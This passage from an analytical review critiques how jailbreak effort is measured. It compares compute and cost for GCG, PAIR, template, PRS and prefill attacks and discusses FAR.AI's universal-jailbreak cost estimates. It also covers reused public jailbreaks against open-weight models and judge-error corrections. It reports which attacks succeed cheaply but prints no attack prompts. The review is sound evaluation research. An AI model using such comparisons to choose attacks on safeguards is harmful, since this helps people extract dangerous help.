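Average efficiency also allows a comparison between attacks that don't reach 50% success. In the SFT row, neither PAIR nor GCG reached 50%, but PAIR's efficiency was 0.0032 per TFLOP and GCG's was 0.0006, or roughly 310 and 1,700 TFLOPs per success.

Ehghaghi and colleagues describe RLVR as a notably higher barrier to GCG than DPO, since it took about 11 TFLOPs more. The 95% confidence intervals are ±24 TFLOPs for DPO and ±20 TFLOPs for RLVR, so chance could easily explain the difference. These intervals come from repeating the attacks with different seeds on the same requests, and using different requests would add further uncertainty.

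Deliberate safety training had more mixed effects. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that Alibaba trained further, by reinforcement learning, to resist harmful requests. These are the JailbreakBench results for both:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B, TFLOPs to 50% | SafeRL, TFLOPs to 50% | Qwen3-4B, success after ten steps | SafeRL, success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 24.2 | 29.4 | 83% | 84% |
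| PAIR | 37.6 | 59.1 | 96% | 74% |
| GCG | not reached | 233.3 | 28% | 63% |

After safety training, templates needed about a fifth more computation, but the number of requests they eventually succeeded on didn't change. The training protected the model against PAIR, but GCG succeeded more than twice as often as before. The researchers attribute this to training on adversarial prompts in natural language, which GCG's suffixes don't resemble. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it.

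On HarmBench, the two PAIR curves cross, with SafeRL easier to jailbreak than the other model at small budgets and harder at large ones. If success rates were compared at only one budget, the model that appeared more robust would depend on the budget chosen.

The computation required also varied by subject. With templates on SafeRL, reaching 50% risk took about five times as much computation for harassment and bullying as for cybercrime. On JailbreakBench, expert advice required the most computation, about three times as much as privacy, which required the least. JailbreakBench has only about ten requests per category, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could change a category's result substantially. In a few HarmBench categories, attacks on SafeRL produced more risk per TFLOP, on average, than attacks on the original model. The paper's main text lists these categories as cybercrime, illegal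 activities, and chemical and biological weapons, but a figure caption lists misinformation instead of chemical and biological weapons.

### What the totals include

Ehghaghi and colleagues report that templates reached 50% risk on Qwen2.5-0.5B at 8.2 TFLOPs on HarmBench. Templates could not have reached 50% with so little computation, because each judgement takes at least 28 TFLOPs. Even if every attack had succeeded at the first step, a straight line from zero to 100% at 28 TFLOPs would have crossed 50% at about 14 TFLOPs.

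The totals can't leave out the judge's computation either. Generating ten responses of 320 tokens with a half-billion-parameter model takes only 3.2 TFLOPs, and half the attacks had stopped before 8.2 TFLOPs was reached. The reported totals must include something else, and the judge is the only other term in the paper's formula for a template step.

The appendix explains part of the discrepancy. Before judging, the researchers cut the prompt to 1,000 characters and the response to 1,500. At about four characters per token, that is some 600 tokens, or perhaps 1,000 with the judge's instructions. A judgement would then take 16 TFLOPs, which is still too many to match the published totals. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the published totals and success rates would fit roughly 3 to 8 TFLOPs per judgement, or 200 to 500 tokens. The judge ran in a compressed 4-bit format, and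 dividing by four to account for that would give about the right figure, although compression saves memory without reducing the number of operations. The researchers may have made this adjustment, but that is a guess, and the rest of the discrepancy remains unexplained.

From Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-7B, the compute needed to reach 50% risk on HarmBench rose 20-fold for GCG, a gradient attack. For templates, it rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against gradient attacks but nearly as vulnerable as smaller models to attacks that need little compute.

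Much of that contrast probably comes from the accounting. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 15 times as much computation to process. If only the target's computation counted, an attack that needed the same number of steps on both models would need 15 times as much computation on the larger one. The computation for templates rose by far less, even though they worked slightly less often on the larger model, probably because both models had the same judge, which adds the same amount of computation to each step. Judging is counted as 3 to 8 TFLOPs, which is more than nine tenths of a template step on the small model and about half or more on the large one. Without the judge, the computation for templates would have risen by something like 20-fold or more. GCG's increase would also be steeper, but by a smaller factor, since judging is a smaller part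 of its steps.

Larger Qwen2.5 models did resist GCG better, regardless of how computation is counted. After ten steps, GCG's success rate was 99% on the smallest model and 73% on the largest, while the rate for templates was 99% on the smallest and 94% on the largest. This difference between the attacks is much smaller than 20-fold against 2.8-fold.

Measuring effort in FLOPs makes large models look more robust than they are. A model 15 times the size takes 15 times as much compute per token, for attackers and ordinary users alike, even if it is just as easy to jailbreak. Dividing the compute used for a jailbreak by the compute used for one normal response from the same model would remove this effect.

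### Whether the attacker pays for the judge

In PAIR, the attacker model uses the judge's verdict to write its next prompt, so judging is part of the attack. In a template attack, the verdict only determines when to stop. Somebody running a template attack by hand can read each answer as it arrives, or collect ten and read them all at the end, and reading takes time but no FLOPs. If a judge exists only because researchers need to score thousands of responses, its compute should be counted as part of the experiment, not the attack.

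In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) follow this principle and count the judge's computation only where the attack uses the judge. They measure the computation needed to generate an adversarial prompt, which also has a limitation, because a prompt copied from a website counts as zero computation however long its inventor worked on it.

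Leaving the judge out would strengthen the finding that templates take less computation than GCG, because judging is a larger share of a template step. It would weaken comparisons between models of different sizes, as the Qwen2.5 results show. It is safest to report the computation used by the target, the attacker model and the judge separately, so that readers can add up the parts that apply to them. This would also answer part of an objection from He and colleagues, who note that two attacks with equal FLOPs may differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to the target's operator.

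### Ten steps of GCG

In these results, "not reached" means not reached within ten steps, which is a very short run for GCG. The standard 500-step run tests 200 times as many candidates, and Zou and colleagues needed that full run to break 56% of individual AdvBench requests on Llama-2-7B. Each step replaces one token, so after ten steps at least half of a 20-token suffix is still the exclamation marks it started with. An infinite compute to 50% risk therefore does not show that GCG can't break the model.

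The short run also limits what their transfer experiment can show. They optimised suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B, then tested them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model although its weights are public. Qwen3-8B complied with 15% of the HarmBench requests and 6% of the JailbreakBench requests. Without knowing how often it complies when the requests have no suffix, it isn't clear how much of this was due to the suffixes.

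Transfer was still fairly efficient, because nearly all the computation took place on a tiny model. On HarmBench it produced 0.0049 risk per TFLOP, or about 200 TFLOPs per success. GCG run directly on Qwen3-4B, a target half the size, produced 0.0009, or about 1,100 TFLOPs per success. Transfer would be the better choice for someone who would accept any harmful answer from the list, but it is of little use to someone who needs a particular one, since it failed on 85% of requests.

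Success on Qwen3-8B rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. Ehghaghi and colleagues infer that suffix quality and the target's robustness limit success, and that more computation would not raise it, but ten steps are too few to support this. When Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes against four models at once, transfer to other models kept improving through the first half of a 500-step run and then began to decline, apparently because the suffixes became too specialised. Their suffixes had to work across many requests, so the timing may differ for suffixes made for one request, but the early plateau could easily be temporary.

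### Larger budgets

With much more computation, token search can succeed more often than rewriting by an attacker model. Boreiko and colleagues compared five attacks on ten open-weight models, using 300 HarmBench requests and a system message that told every model to be safe. They ran GCG with HarmBench's settings instead of stopping after ten steps. GCG succeeded on 28% of requests on average, compared with 13% for PAIR, and it did better than PAIR on nine of the ten models.

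PRS was the strongest attack by far, with an average success rate of 89%. It places the request in a template that an expert wrote and tuned by hand, then makes random changes to a suffix, keeping those that make an agreeing answer more probable. Like GCG, it searches over tokens, but it doesn't need gradients. Because it starts from an expert's template, its success is also evidence that good templates help.

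On Llama-2-7B, PRS used a median of $3.42 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, or 34,200 TFLOPs. The largest compute to 50% risk for any Tulu 3 model was 494 TFLOPs, less than 2% of that. The exact ratio means little because the PRS figure is too high. Boreiko and colleagues calculated it as if the model never reused earlier work when processing a text. But the difference in scale helps to explain why the two studies favour different attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured which attack works soonest, while Boreiko and colleagues gave slow searches time to finish on models with a protective system message.

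In the same study, changing the defence increased the computation an attack needed without making it less successful. Boreiko and colleagues first built a filter that rejects prompts containing pairs of tokens that rarely occur together in ordinary text, and adjusted PRS to get past it. On the first 50 requests, success against Llama-2-7B fell from 90% to 62%, and the median computation rose to 51,700 TFLOPs. They then tried a filter that uses the language model's own estimate of how natural a prompt is. Success was again 62%, but the median computation rose to 234,000 TFLOPs, because checking each candidate now required running a language model instead of looking up values in a table.

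Measured by work factor, the second filter is 4.5 times as good as the first. Boreiko and colleagues disagree with this conclusion, arguing that the extra computation creates a false sense of security because researchers with a fixed budget would run out of computation before finding attacks that exist. This is a valid concern for testing, since a low success rate against a defence that takes more computation to attack may only mean that the tester stopped early. An attacker who has the same methods and can't switch the filter off still needs the extra computation, though a more efficient way to check candidates could quickly eliminate that need.

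### Fitting a curve to computation

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four types of attack on a single FLOP axis: optimisation, rewriting by a model that learns from earlier failures, sampling many candidates and selecting among them, and genetic search, which combines and mutates prompts. They tested these on several model families and sizes, and fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's progress. In its simplest form, this curve is

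$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-C/C_0}\right)$$

where $S$ is the success score after computation $C$. The parameter $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the attack approaches, and $C_0$ sets how quickly it gets there. The attack reaches half its ceiling at $C = C_0 \ln 2$, or about $0.69\,C_0$. If the ceiling is 80% and $C_0$ is 144 TFLOPs, the curve passes 40% at 100 TFLOPs, 60% at 200 and 70% at 300, halving the remaining distance each time.

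Describing an attack by both $C_0$ and its ceiling shows differences that a single efficiency figure can't. One attack may have a small $C_0$ and a low ceiling, so it quickly succeeds on the easy requests and then stalls. Another may be slow but eventually succeed on nearly all requests. The first is more efficient for an attacker with little computation, but the second is more dangerous if the attacker is patient.

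The formula also approximates the success rate of attacks that make independent attempts. If each attempt uses computation $c$ and succeeds with a small probability $p$, the chance of success within total computation $C$ is close to $1 - e^{-pC/c}$, which is the same curve with a ceiling of 100% and $C_0 = c/p$. A lower ceiling would mean that the attack never succeeds on some requests.

The fitted ceiling, $S_{\max}$, describes progress within the budgets tested and isn't a reliable forecast for larger ones. When requests differ widely in difficulty, success keeps growing slowly over a very wide range of budgets, as it did for Best-of-N on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over a short part of that range, the curve can look as if it is levelling off, and a saturating exponential fitted there would put the ceiling too low.

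*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) gives another reason to expect attacks to succeed more often with larger budgets. It mostly studies classification tasks, in which the attacker tries to make a model mislabel a text. Success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, both on undefended models and on models trained to withstand attacks. Getting a model to give detailed harmful help is a different problem, so the result is weak evidence about the exact shape of a jailbreak curve.

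Wang and colleagues found that attacks which rewrite prompts in ordinary language generally used computation more efficiently than optimisation-based attacks. To find out why, they treated rewriting as a kind of optimisation too, with each new prompt as a step towards one that works. They then compared the steps that different methods took from the same state, so that none had a better starting point, and found that rewriting made more progress per step.

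This is unsurprising given how the attacks work. A GCG step runs the model on hundreds of candidates to change one token, while an attacker model can change the whole framing of a request in a single generation. GCG also optimizes for a response that opens by agreeing, which doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. An attacker model that is given the last refusal can tailor its next prompt to the reason for it, although it can also drift from the original request, as the file-sharing example shows.

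This agrees with Ehghaghi and colleagues, who found that PAIR reached 50% risk with less computation than GCG on every model where both attacks reached that level. For example, on Tulu 3 after DPO, PAIR needed 88.6 TFLOPs and GCG needed 482.9. The agreement matters because Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks and compared individual moves as well as final totals. Boreiko and colleagues' results don't contradict this finding, since an attack can use less computation per success on easy requests and still succeed on fewer requests in the end.

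Both FLOP studies also found large differences between kinds of harm, but their results don't clearly agree on which are easiest to elicit. Wang and colleagues found that misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other harms. With templates on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, cybercrime took the least compute of the HarmBench categories. Safety training may cover some subjects better than others. If so, the order would change from model to model, and the average compute across all subjects would be a poor guide to how much an attacker needs for one of them.

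## The cost of finding one attack that works on most requests

An attack can have a high success rate even if no single prompt works widely. PAIR and GCG normally build a new prompt for each request, so an attack could succeed on all 100 requests in a test by using 100 different prompts, each useless for the other 99 requests. That is enough for someone with one question, but an attacker with hundreds would rather have a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that succeeds on most harmful requests in a domain, above a stated threshold. Finding one may take more work, but the attacker only has to do that work once.

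### Spreading the cost of development

Suppose that developing an attack costs $F$, each attempt with the finished attack costs $c$, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. A harmful answer takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the average cost of each of $n$ answers is

$$\frac{F + n\,c/p}{n} = \frac{F}{n} + \frac{c}{p}$$

$F$ and $c$ can be in dollars or seconds, as long as both use the same unit. The table's example is an invented attack that took 15 minutes to develop. Each attempt takes 20 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time.

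| Harmful answers | Development time per answer | Attempt time per answer | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 s | 25 s | 925 s |
| 10 | 90 s | 25 s | 115 s |
| 100 | 9 s | 25 s | 34 s |
| 1,000 | 0.9 s | 25 s | 25.9 s |

The two parts are equal at $n = Fp/c$, which is 36 answers here. Well beyond that point, even a tenfold change in development time makes little difference. An attacker could also skip development and repeat each request until it works. If a plain request succeeded 10% of the time, each answer would take 200 seconds, and the universal jailbreak would be faster for six or more answers.

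The formula assumes that an attacker who fails can try again or move on to another request, so it doesn't apply to someone who needs a particular answer that the attack can't produce.

How large $n$ can get depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts a closed model can block a jailbreak after noticing it, which forces the attacker to spend $F$ again. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. An attack on those copies keeps working indefinitely, and if its inventor publishes it, $n$ includes the answers that everyone else gets with it.

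### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of development

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, from July 2026, uses the best-developed method for putting a price on $F$. Timm and colleagues applied it only to closed models, using the prices companies charge for access, but the same arithmetic would work for an open-weight model if the cost of running the model replaced those prices.

The researchers started from 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and each combination is a fixed attack that doesn't adapt to the target's replies. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the main types of attack, and an experienced red-teamer picked another 500. The test set had 72 requests in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber). A combination counted as a universal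 jailbreak for a given model and domain if it succeeded on at least 54 of the domain's 72 requests (75%).

Running every combination on every request would have taken 2.16 million attempts for four models. Timm and colleagues instead tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from that domain if it succeeded on fewer than four. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 more requests, again requiring success on at least half, and used all 72 requests only for combinations that passed both stages. A combination that succeeds on exactly 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so the eight-request screen loses few good combinations.

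The cost estimate imagines an attacker who follows a simpler version of this procedure. The attacker draws combinations at random, tries each on eight requests, and discards it unless at least four attempts succeed. Survivors get a longer test of 103 attempts, and the attacker stops at the first one that succeeds on at least 75% of them. The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of how large a sample has to be to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75%:

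$$\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} + 0.842\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 102.6$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a 5% chance of accepting an attack whose true rate is 75% and an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. But the pass mark in the cost estimate is 78 successes out of 103, and an attack with a true rate of 75% would meet that mark nearly half the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a pass mark of about 85.

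Leaving out some details, the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak is then

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\left(8 + 95\,\bar{s}\right) \times \frac{V}{W} \times D$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average price of an attempt, $\bar{s}$ is the share of combinations that pass the screen, $V$ is the number of combinations in the pool, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests. $D$ is a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose that attempts cost 5 cents, 5% of 1,000 combinations pass the screen, and ten pass both tests. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per combination on average and goes through about 100 combinations, which costs $64 before the correction. Without the screen, every combination would get 103 attempts and the search would cost $515.

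The correction $D$ depends on how much the successful attacks have in common. The overlap between two attacks is the number of techniques they share, divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique that every combination in the pool uses. For $k$ equally successful attacks with the same overlap $\rho$ between every pair, the correction works out to

$$D = 1 + (k-1)\rho$$

If the ten attacks have an overlap of 0.5, then $D = 5.5$ and the estimate rises from $64 to $351. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. That is reasonable as a claim about the model, but it doesn't fit the attacker they describe. Someone who draws combinations at random will find the first of ten working attacks equally soon whether or not the ten are similar. The correction for overlap makes more sense as a measure of how many attacks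 a developer could stop with one fix. A developer can't fix weights that people have already downloaded, so there is little reason to apply the correction to them.

### Prices for four closed models

The table gives the main results. Its last column is the modelled cost of finding one universal jailbreak in a particular domain, for an attacker who uses the screen.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert choices | Average spending per jailbreak found | Expected cost of finding one, by domain |
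|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini cover four domains, because Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for either model in biology.

The random search on Grok cost about $3,650 in total and found 63 jailbreaks, an average of $58 each. A jailbreak counted once if it worked in at least one of the five domains, even if it worked in several. The $102 to $206 estimate is for someone who wants a jailbreak for one particular domain and stops after finding it. It assumes a longer final test than the study's 72 requests and includes the correction for near-duplicates. An attacker with $58 therefore couldn't count on finding a jailbreak.

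FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), blurs this difference by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The paper supports neither the cost nor the claim about every domain, since $58 is an average over jailbreaks that each worked in at least one domain, and none of them was universal in biology. The announcement also puts the cost for Grok in the cyber domain at $24, again an average over all the jailbreaks found. That is the lowest average of Grok's four domains, but the expected cost of finding one cyber jailbreak is $206, the highest of the four, perhaps because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates.

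On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of random combinations. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any particular model. At the expert's success rates, an attacker would usually need to test only one or two combinations, and most of the expense would be in confirming that they work. The prices in the table come from random search and leave out both the expert's experience and the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so Timm and colleagues use them to compare models, not as an absolute price for attackers without the toolkit.

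The absolute amounts also depend on choices in the method. With a screen of three requests instead of eight, the median cost across domains falls from $164 to $122 for Grok and from $393 to $285 for Gemini. With 30 requests, the medians rise to $323 and $979. Raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak lowers the estimated cost, even though an attack that meets a stricter threshold also meets a looser one, because the sample-size formula requires fewer attempts when the success rate is close to 100%. Much of the estimated cost thus pays for statistical confidence, which a real attacker may not want. An attacker could also confirm a jailbreak on the requests they care about and keep the answers. The order of the four models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much better supported than the amounts.

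The cost of developing a jailbreak, per harmful answer, falls quickly as the attacker reuses it. The random search made at least 40,000 attempts on Grok, so each attempt cost at most about 9 cents. At a 75% success rate, an attacker who already has a jailbreak pays at most about 12 cents per harmful answer. Spreading a search cost of $102 over 1,000 answers adds about 10 cents to each.

### What it means to find none

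No finite search can show that a model has no universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues use a statistical shortcut, the rule of three, to turn "none found" into a minimum cost. If a share $q$ of the combinations in the pool are universal jailbreaks, the chance that $N$ random draws include none is $(1-q)^N$. This drops to 5% when

$$q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 1,000 random draws without a success, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations in the pool are universal jailbreaks. Finding one by random draws would then take at least 333 tests on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives the minimum average cost of the search.

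In a pool of 100 million combinations, a share of 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks, so the search could have missed a very large number of them. Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200, but this is a minimum for the average cost, and an individual attacker could spend less. At a share of 0.3%, an attacker would have a 26% chance of success within the first 100 combinations.

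Another problem is that the minimum is $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, even though the formula uses each model's own average price per attempt. It is also the same for an attacker who screens combinations and one who gives every combination the full 103 attempts, although screening should lower it under the formula. If almost nothing passes the screen, each combination takes about 8 attempts instead of 103, and the minimum would be closer to $1,100. Finding a universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models would then cost at least 5 to 11 times as much as for Grok, whereas *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a gap of more than a hundredfold. This doesn't affect the finding that the same 1,500 combinations produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models and none on the other two.

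The judge's errors make successful attacks easier to miss. When FAR.AI checked the judge, it had missed nearly a quarter of real successes, so if the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third, even an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average. The misses can't have been quite that even, because ten of the expert's combinations reached the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier version. Filters probably better explain the lack of biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini. When Timm and colleagues sent plain biology requests with no attack, Grok's provider blocked over 80% of them before the model generated anything, and Gemini's blocked at least 97%. Gemini's provider blocked almost none in the other domains.

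The minimum cost applies only to the pool from which the random combinations were drawn. That pool leaves out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, including PAIR, and every attack that uses gradients, such as GCG. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would have cost too much, and they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The 500 expert choices are additional evidence of robustness, but the rule of three doesn't apply to them because they weren't a random sample. The pool also leaves out prefill, so a minimum from it could be far too high for an open-weight model, even if the calculation were otherwise right.

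### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI has also looked for universal jailbreaks in open-weight models, using simpler tests that measured working time instead of dollars. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused all the requests when they were made plainly. The researchers then tried three attacks, each of which reuses the same text for every request.

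| Attack | Access needed | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing public jailbreak | User message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| New prompt | User message and system message | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| New prefill attack | User message, system message and start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, so all of them would pass FAR.AI's 75% threshold. Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model performed almost as well as usual on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, so the jailbreak tax was small. They ran everything through DeepSeek's official interface, which let them write the system message and the start of the answer. An attacker therefore needed neither the weights nor special hardware.

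The prefill attack used the most access, but it took 150 minutes, ten times as long as the public jailbreak, and worked no better. An attacker with more access can still use the public jailbreak, so extra access can't make the best available attack harder. For someone who can use all three attacks, the relevant time is 15 minutes.

In later work at FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues collected ten responses to each of their 360 test requests from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to prepare the leaderboard's scoring criteria. Averaged over those 3,600 responses, 15 minutes of jailbreak development would be a quarter of a second per response, and 150 minutes would be two and a half seconds.

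Kimi K3.1 Pro gave similar results six months later. Moonshot AI released it through its own apps and programming interface on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. On 9 November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of plain requests. When they began each of its answers with the same short piece of text, the highest rate they reported was 99.4%. The attack worked in every threat domain they tested.

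Both models, like the closed ones, fit the earlier finding that how often a model gives harmful help when asked directly doesn't predict how it does under attack. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 requests ten times with no attack, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave harmful help on only one request. But the random search found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

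Running a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro may cost more than breaking it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision, or one byte per parameter. The weights alone would then fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, or 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, so most attackers would have to rent it or use a hosting company that lets customers write the start of the answer. They would pay for every attempt, so $c$ is not negligible even though $F$ is tiny.

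Moonshot took a precaution that affects how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker, rather than how much effort it takes. According to Constantin, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, still far more than the 33.3% solved by the previous model, Kimi K3. An attacker who gets past the released model's refusals therefore has a model that solves only about a tenth fewer of these tasks than the version trained with the removed material.

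### What "15 minutes" measures

The quickest attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one that somebody had made for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. Struppek and colleagues used it unchanged. The 15 minutes measure how long it takes to reuse an existing attack, so they can't include the time its inventor spent on it or the time other people spent on jailbreaks that failed.

The 15 minutes it took to reuse the old jailbreak is a fair upper estimate of the time an attacker needs today if they know where to look, since they can rely on other people's work. It also shows that DeepSeek released a new model without fixing a publicly known weakness in the old one. But it is a poor measure of how hard it is to find a new way past the model's refusals. If nobody had posted the old jailbreak, the shortest time in the test would have been 45 minutes, even though the model's weights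 would have been exactly the same.

The 45 and 150 minutes are closer to a true development time because those attacks were new, but they still depend on who did the work. Two of the three researchers had recently run the large study of prefill attacks, which presumably helped. Struppek and colleagues describe the attacks as within reach of low-skill attackers because they require no complex programming or machine learning expertise. That is plausible, particularly for the public jailbreak, but the researchers don't report timing any novices. They give one approximate time per attack and don't mention how many other ideas they tried and abandoned. If they dropped several before finding one that worked, the average time to develop a successful attack would be longer, just as the average number of queries is higher when failed attempts are included.

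*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also gives a figure of 15 minutes, for the time someone would need to find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks with a web search. They would still have to combine the parts and check that the result is reliable. The two 15-minute figures shouldn't be compared, even though both describe attacks that rely on public material.

A useful estimate of the time needed to jailbreak an open-weight model would separate the time to find and check an existing attack from the time to develop a new one, including time spent on failed ideas. The time to find and check an existing attack can fall suddenly when someone publishes a jailbreak that works, and it won't rise again for copies of the model that people already have.

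## Comparing open-weight models with one another

Someone choosing between open-weight models may want the one that takes the most effort to jailbreak. Many jailbreak success rates have been published, but most come from different tests, and even a single test can measure two models in different ways.

### When two success rates measure the same thing

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens an attack success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial. The survival rate describes the patients in the trial, but doctors use it to estimate how future patients will do. Likewise, the share of 100 test requests on which an attack succeeded can be used to estimate the probability that it would succeed on another request of the same kind. That probability has a definite value only after someone has specified what counts as success, which kinds of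 request matter, what the attacker may do, and how several attempts combine into one result.

Researchers at Microsoft set two conditions for comparing success rates. "Conceptual coherence" means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. For example, a new drug's two-year survival rate shouldn't be compared with an old drug's three-year rate. "Measurement validity" means that each test gives a good estimate of its probability.

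Results from different jailbreak studies are often hard to compare because the studies count attempts differently. The paper that introduced the Generation Exploitation attack reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama-2-13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while GCG got only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses give a 98% chance of at least one success. Two models would be just as hard to compare if one had received 392 attempts per request and the other only one.

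Sampling settings can also create a difference in measured success rates between models. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the success rate over 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had at least a small chance of success, and repeated attempts make a success more likely. Two models with the same success rate on one attempt could therefore have different rates after 49, only because their developers chose different default temperatures.

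### A judge that errs differently on two models

Measurement validity can fail even if the whole set-up is identical. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, that each produce harmful responses to exactly half of all attacks. The same judge evaluates both and is right 80% of the time on each. It nevertheless reports a success rate of 46% for A and 60% for B. These figures determine how the judge must have classified 1,000 responses from each system:

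| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 80 | 150 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system. On A it mostly misses harmful responses, and on B it mostly flags harmless ones. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags, the expected result is

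$$\text{ASR} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}$$

The corrected success rate is $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16) = 0.5$ for A and $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30) = 0.5$ for B. The correction requires measuring $t$ and $f$ separately for each system. Uncorrected rates can rank the systems in the wrong order. If attacks truly succeeded 60% of the time on A and 40% on B, the uncorrected rates would be 52% for A and 54% for B.

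The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an attack that two judges scored on the same two closed models. With a judge based on fixed rules, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% and 36%.

Comparisons can also mislead when some of the test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a list of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Without any attack, success rates on it ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that of the ten requests about political activities, one would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. On a list like this, a model that helps with legitimate questions looks less safe than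 one that refuses them.

### What testers have to keep the same

Together with the effects of budgets and access on measured effort, these examples suggest a short checklist. Results for two models are comparable if the testers used the same

1. requests, all of them really harmful;
2. definition of success, and a judge with known error rates on each model;
3. access, including control over the system message and the start of the answer, and any filters run by the host;
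4. attack, including the attacker model;
5. limit on effort, stopping rule and way of combining attempts;
6. policy on settings such as temperature and reasoning.

A comparison of effort also needs the same unit, with failed attacks included.

A comparison can keep the attack the same by running one search procedure on every model, even if the resulting jailbreaks differ. This can be fairer than sending every model the same text, since a fixed jailbreak may happen to suit one model. Attackers can use a small number of trial requests to learn which of many known jailbreaks works best on a given model, and this has produced average success rates of up to 97% across 15 open-weight models. But an attack that strong leaves little difference between most models' success rates. With an average of 97%, one model could be as low as 55% only if the other 14 were all at 100%.

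### Ten models under one multi-turn attack

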